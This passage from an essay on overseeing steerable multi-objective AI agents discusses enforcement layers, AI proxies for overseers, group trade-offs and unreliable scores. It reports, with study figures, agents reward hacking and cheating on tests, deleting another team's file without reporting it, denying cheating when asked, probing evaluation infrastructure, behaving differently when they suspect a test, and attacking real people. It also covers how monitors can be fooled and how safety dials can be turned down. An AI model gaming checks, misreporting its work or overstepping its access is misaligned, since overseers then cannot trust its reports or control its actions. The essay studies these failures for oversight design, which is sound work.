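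Limits also suit absolute priorities better than a dial does. But in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou and colleagues point out that which limits apply can depend on the situation, so limits help only if a person or some software recognises the situation correctly.

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, propose an architecture for enforcing such limits. An agent proposes an action, and a separate component returns a safety score, its uncertainty about that score, and a measure of how thoroughly anyone has audited cases of this kind. An enforcement layer then applies a simple rule:

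- If the uncertainty is too high or the audit coverage too thin, it stops the action and sends the case for checking.
- If the action looks unsafe and the uncertainty is acceptable, it blocks the action.
- If the action looks safe and the uncertainty is acceptable, it lets the action through.

In one example, a hospital's AI assistant drafts a reply to a patient who reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a drug. The hospital has audited few replies of this kind, so the draft is checked even if its safety score is good. People set the norms, thresholds and escalation rules and approve new versions, while software handles individual cases. When someone finds a gap, engineers can often fix the safety component without retraining the agent.

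Malomgré and Simoens show that the design runs, but acknowledge that they don't yet have evidence for every use they have in mind. Checking actions still requires human attention, and the thresholds determine how much. If the enforcement layer escalated 1% of 10,000 actions and each took as long as one of the Málaga sessions, the organisation would need three or four people to clear the queue. At 5% it would need about 15, and would be under strong pressure to relax the thresholds.

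### Letting an AI answer for the overseer

An organisation could also have an AI system answer in the overseer's place. *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, a 2025 framework, has a language model use a person's stated preferences to choose among options judged on several objectives. A proxy like this can make 10,000 choices a day, so the overseer's job becomes checking the proxy.

A few overseers can manage this for common mistakes. Suppose the proxy agrees with the overseer on 90% of choices and the overseer checks a random 35 each day. Over a five-day week, the overseer would expect to disagree with 17 or 18 of 175 choices. If agreement fell to 80%, there would be about 35 disagreements, an increase that is hard to miss. The sample could stay about the same size even if the organisation had a million choices a day.

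Sampling is poor at catching rare mistakes. A disastrous choice that happens once in 10,000 choices would turn up in the overseer's sample about once in 286 working days, which is more than a year. The overseer can therefore use sampling to check whether the proxy has roughly the right trade-off, but must rely on limits to catch disasters.

*Let's Have a Conversation*, a 2026 paper on AI agents for interactive optimisation, observes that the exchange with the agent helps people discover their preferences. An overseer loses this benefit when a proxy answers for them using last year's instructions. If the proxy learned from recorded choices, it may also have learned from those the overseer made by default or when tired. The paper notes that the person's final decision depends partly on what the agent recommended. If the agent makes the recommendations and a similar model responds to them, a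 decision can be made without any human preference influencing it.

A sensible compromise would be for the proxy to answer only when several plausible estimates of the overseer's weight lead to the same choice. If A is best at every weight from 0.55 to 0.85 and the proxy assigns a high probability to that range, it can answer without interrupting the overseer. If the best choice depends on where in the range the weight lies, the proxy should put the question in the queue.

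### When several people have to live with the result

One overseer's choice often affects other people. Suppose six people in the office put a weight of 0.7 on work and the other four put a weight of 0.3. The average weight is 0.54, and the weighted sum then selects A, which is worth 69 to the six and 41 to the four. B is worth 50 to everyone, so the worst-off people would get more from B than from A, but no average of their weights selects B.

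Taking turns is a third possibility. If the agent runs A on six days in ten and C on the other four, the average result is worth about 58 to the six people and 52 to the four. Both groups do better than under B, provided they can put up with the bad days. Even if better elicitation gave the overseer everyone's exact weights, the overseer would still have to choose between the largest total, the best result for the worst-off and a fair rota.

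Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, suggests agreeing some rules in advance for an AI system that helps large groups write joint statements. The system balances how many people would endorse a statement against how well it represents minority views. Before a discussion begins, facilitators and participants' representatives would agree a permitted range for each weight and sign a document setting out when anyone may change the weight. The facilitator could then favour diversity in early rounds and agreement in later ones without asking the group each time. Participants could challenge wording that misrepresents them up to three times a round, with extra challenges for people whose views are underrepresented.

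Nobody has tried this proposal on a group, but it uses people's attention well because they negotiate once and the facilitator steers many times. It would work badly for an agent like the cleaner, however, because even if the office agreed to keep the weight on work between 0.45 and 0.55, the overseer could still switch between A and C, which are as far apart as any two policies on the front. The office would do better to agree on ranges for the scores, such as at least 45 for quiet.

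Some of the people affected by an agent's trade-offs have no say in them. At Pinterest, staff adjust the trade-offs that shape users' feeds. Zhou, Chen and He note that even a user's own preferences can leave out other people, including third parties and future users. An overseer with 35 choices to make each day is unlikely to seek out the people who have been left out.

### Are the scores true?

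Sweeps, limits and proxies all reduce the attention overseers need to give by replacing observation with scores, so a mistake in the scores affects every choice that relies on them.

Sometimes no score measures a behaviour the overseer cares about. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. That agent would score very well on space freed and time taken. An overseer could try every setting without finding one that protects other people's files, because training never rewarded the agent for protecting them under any setting.

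A reported score can also be false. Suppose the cleaning agent's score for work comes from sensors that register empty bins, and training produces a policy E that dumps the bins' contents behind the filing cabinets. E's reported scores are (95, 60), but its true score for work is 15, which makes it worse than C on both objectives. On the reported scores, E dominates A and B, so software that keeps only Pareto-optimal policies will remove both from the menu before the manager sees it. A manager who puts a weight of 0.7 on work gets E, and so does one who puts a weight of 0.3 on it, because E then totals 70.5 and C totals 69. The manager gets C only if the weight on work is below about 0.29.

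AI researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes a task's checks while violating its intent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports how often agents do this across 25 scenarios. In results for models from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives the highest figure as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The best results are encouraging, and they show that capable agents don't inevitably cheat. But if a rate of 0.8% held in everyday use, which the test can't establish, agents doing 10,000 tasks a day would still cheat on 80 of them.

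Cheating can greatly inflate a model's score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, and some individual scores were up to five times too high. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. The strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got passes by cheating, four cheated more than before, and the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure. Telling models not to cheat is an easy first step, but an overseer can't rely on it to prevent all cheating.

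Unintentional measurement errors also do harm, and larger menus increase that harm. Suppose all the policies on a menu are equally good, but each reported score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of 3 reported scores will be about 8 points too high, the highest of 66 about 24, and the highest of 3,003 about 35. A finer grid of settings therefore takes more attention to review and makes the winning score less believable.

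### Can anyone catch the false ones?

Overseers can't rely on asking an agent whether it cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most did not admit it when asked. Watching the agent helps, but AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating. In one test that AISI had misconfigured so that nobody could solve it, the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert.

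*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a more reliable check. Human inspectors and AI judges can both miss cheating, so the test designers plant shortcuts whose use software can detect. An organisation could test every policy on its menu this way and show the rate of cheating next to the scores. The method detects only the use of planted shortcuts, but it takes none of the overseer's time.

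Catching one agent doesn't necessarily protect the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that the system would accept anything that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before seeing any examples. After seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

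These experiments gave agents a clear opportunity to cheat and a shared record, so the percentages won't apply to every fleet. But the experiments do undermine an assumption behind the overseer's random sample, which is that mistakes are independent, so a rate that was low yesterday will probably be low today. A cheat that can spread from agent to agent can go from rare to common between two checks. Vaid's results also suggest removing rejected work from the shared record, since labelling it as rejected offered little protection.

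A score that is accurate in a test can still be wrong elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, evidence from the model's internals suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this affect a choice of some importance. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The main complaint in the post is that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model might behave better in a test or, thinking nothing is at stake, take a risk it would otherwise avoid.

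There is some evidence of the more dangerous kind of error. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident during an AISI evaluation in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people through software they relied on. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So if an overseer tests a safety setting by asking the agent what it would do, the agent could give the right answer and still misbehave.

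Monitoring now typically means having one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. Organisations that plan to rely on AI monitors to save human attention may find that today's monitors work less well on next year's agents.

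### Which mistakes can steering correct?

Steering can correct a wrong trade-off between objectives that are on the list and measured properly. If the office is too loud under A and the score for quiet is accurate, the overseer can fix the noise with one switch to C, without needing to understand how the agent cleans.

Steering can't correct a wrong list of objectives. If the list leaves out privacy, the manager might still protect people's papers by accident, by choosing an agent that does less work and so may pass fewer desks. But the manager can't count on this, because policies with close scores can behave quite differently. An engineer has to add a privacy score or limit, then rescore the stored policies. If none of them is acceptable, the agent needs retraining.

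False scores are worse because the dial still appears to work. The display shows the expected change, and the overseer may become more confident with every adjustment. Sterz and colleagues' term "pseudo-option" describes such a dial well. Neither more attention nor a better elicitation method helps if the overseer is still comparing the same false numbers.

However, an overseer can use the dial to test the scores. Switching from A to C should raise the quiet score by 70 points, which people in the office ought to notice. If the score rises and nobody notices a difference, the measure is probably faulty. The comparison needs evidence that the agent didn't produce and doesn't see in advance, such as an occasional question to staff or a reading from a borrowed sound meter. In a similar check, Pinterest's live tests showed that a predicted gain was really a loss. If the agent might recognise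 a test, the check has to take place during ordinary work, so real people bear the risk of a bad policy.

This suggests that an overseer with 35 choices a day might use, say, 10 of them to check whether the scores match what happened, and then use the other 25 for fine adjustments. The right split is not yet known, but using every choice for adjustments would be a mistake whenever there is much doubt about the scores.

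### Who can turn the safety down?

A dial between helpfulness and safety lets whoever controls it reduce safety. Building the dial also creates the least safe model in its range. For one end of that range, Tsoi and Dönmez trained a model that gave harmlessness no weight. Their training formula can also reverse an objective. They flipped one sign to train models towards shorter answers instead of longer ones, and the same change applied to harmlessness would presumably reward harm.

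Someone who can retrain a model could already make it harmful, so adjustable trade-offs add danger mostly by making this easier. If a model from the unsafe end of the range is already stored, a person only has to copy it. If the trade-off weights are part of the prompt, as in some of the steerable language models described earlier, anyone who can insert text in the right place may be able to change them. A manager with a deadline may also lower the weight on safety for an hour and forget to raise it again.

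Leaving out the dial avoids these problems, but a single setting strict enough for the general public might withhold the frank information about lethal quantities that a doctor treating overdoses needs. An organisation could instead offer a range in which every setting is acceptable, delete the models outside it, give access to the less cautious settings by role, and record who used them and when. An AI proxy shouldn't have that access, because an agent could then gain more freedom just by persuading another AI.

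The limits should be kept separate from the trade-off settings, so that adjusting the settings can't change them. Malomgré and Simoens require a digital signature on each update to their safety component, and add checks against "rollback", which stop an attacker from restoring an older, laxer version. Such checks conflict with one of the main attractions of steering, that people can return to an earlier setting whenever they like. An overseer should be free to do this for trade-offs, but restoring earlier limits should require someone else's approval.
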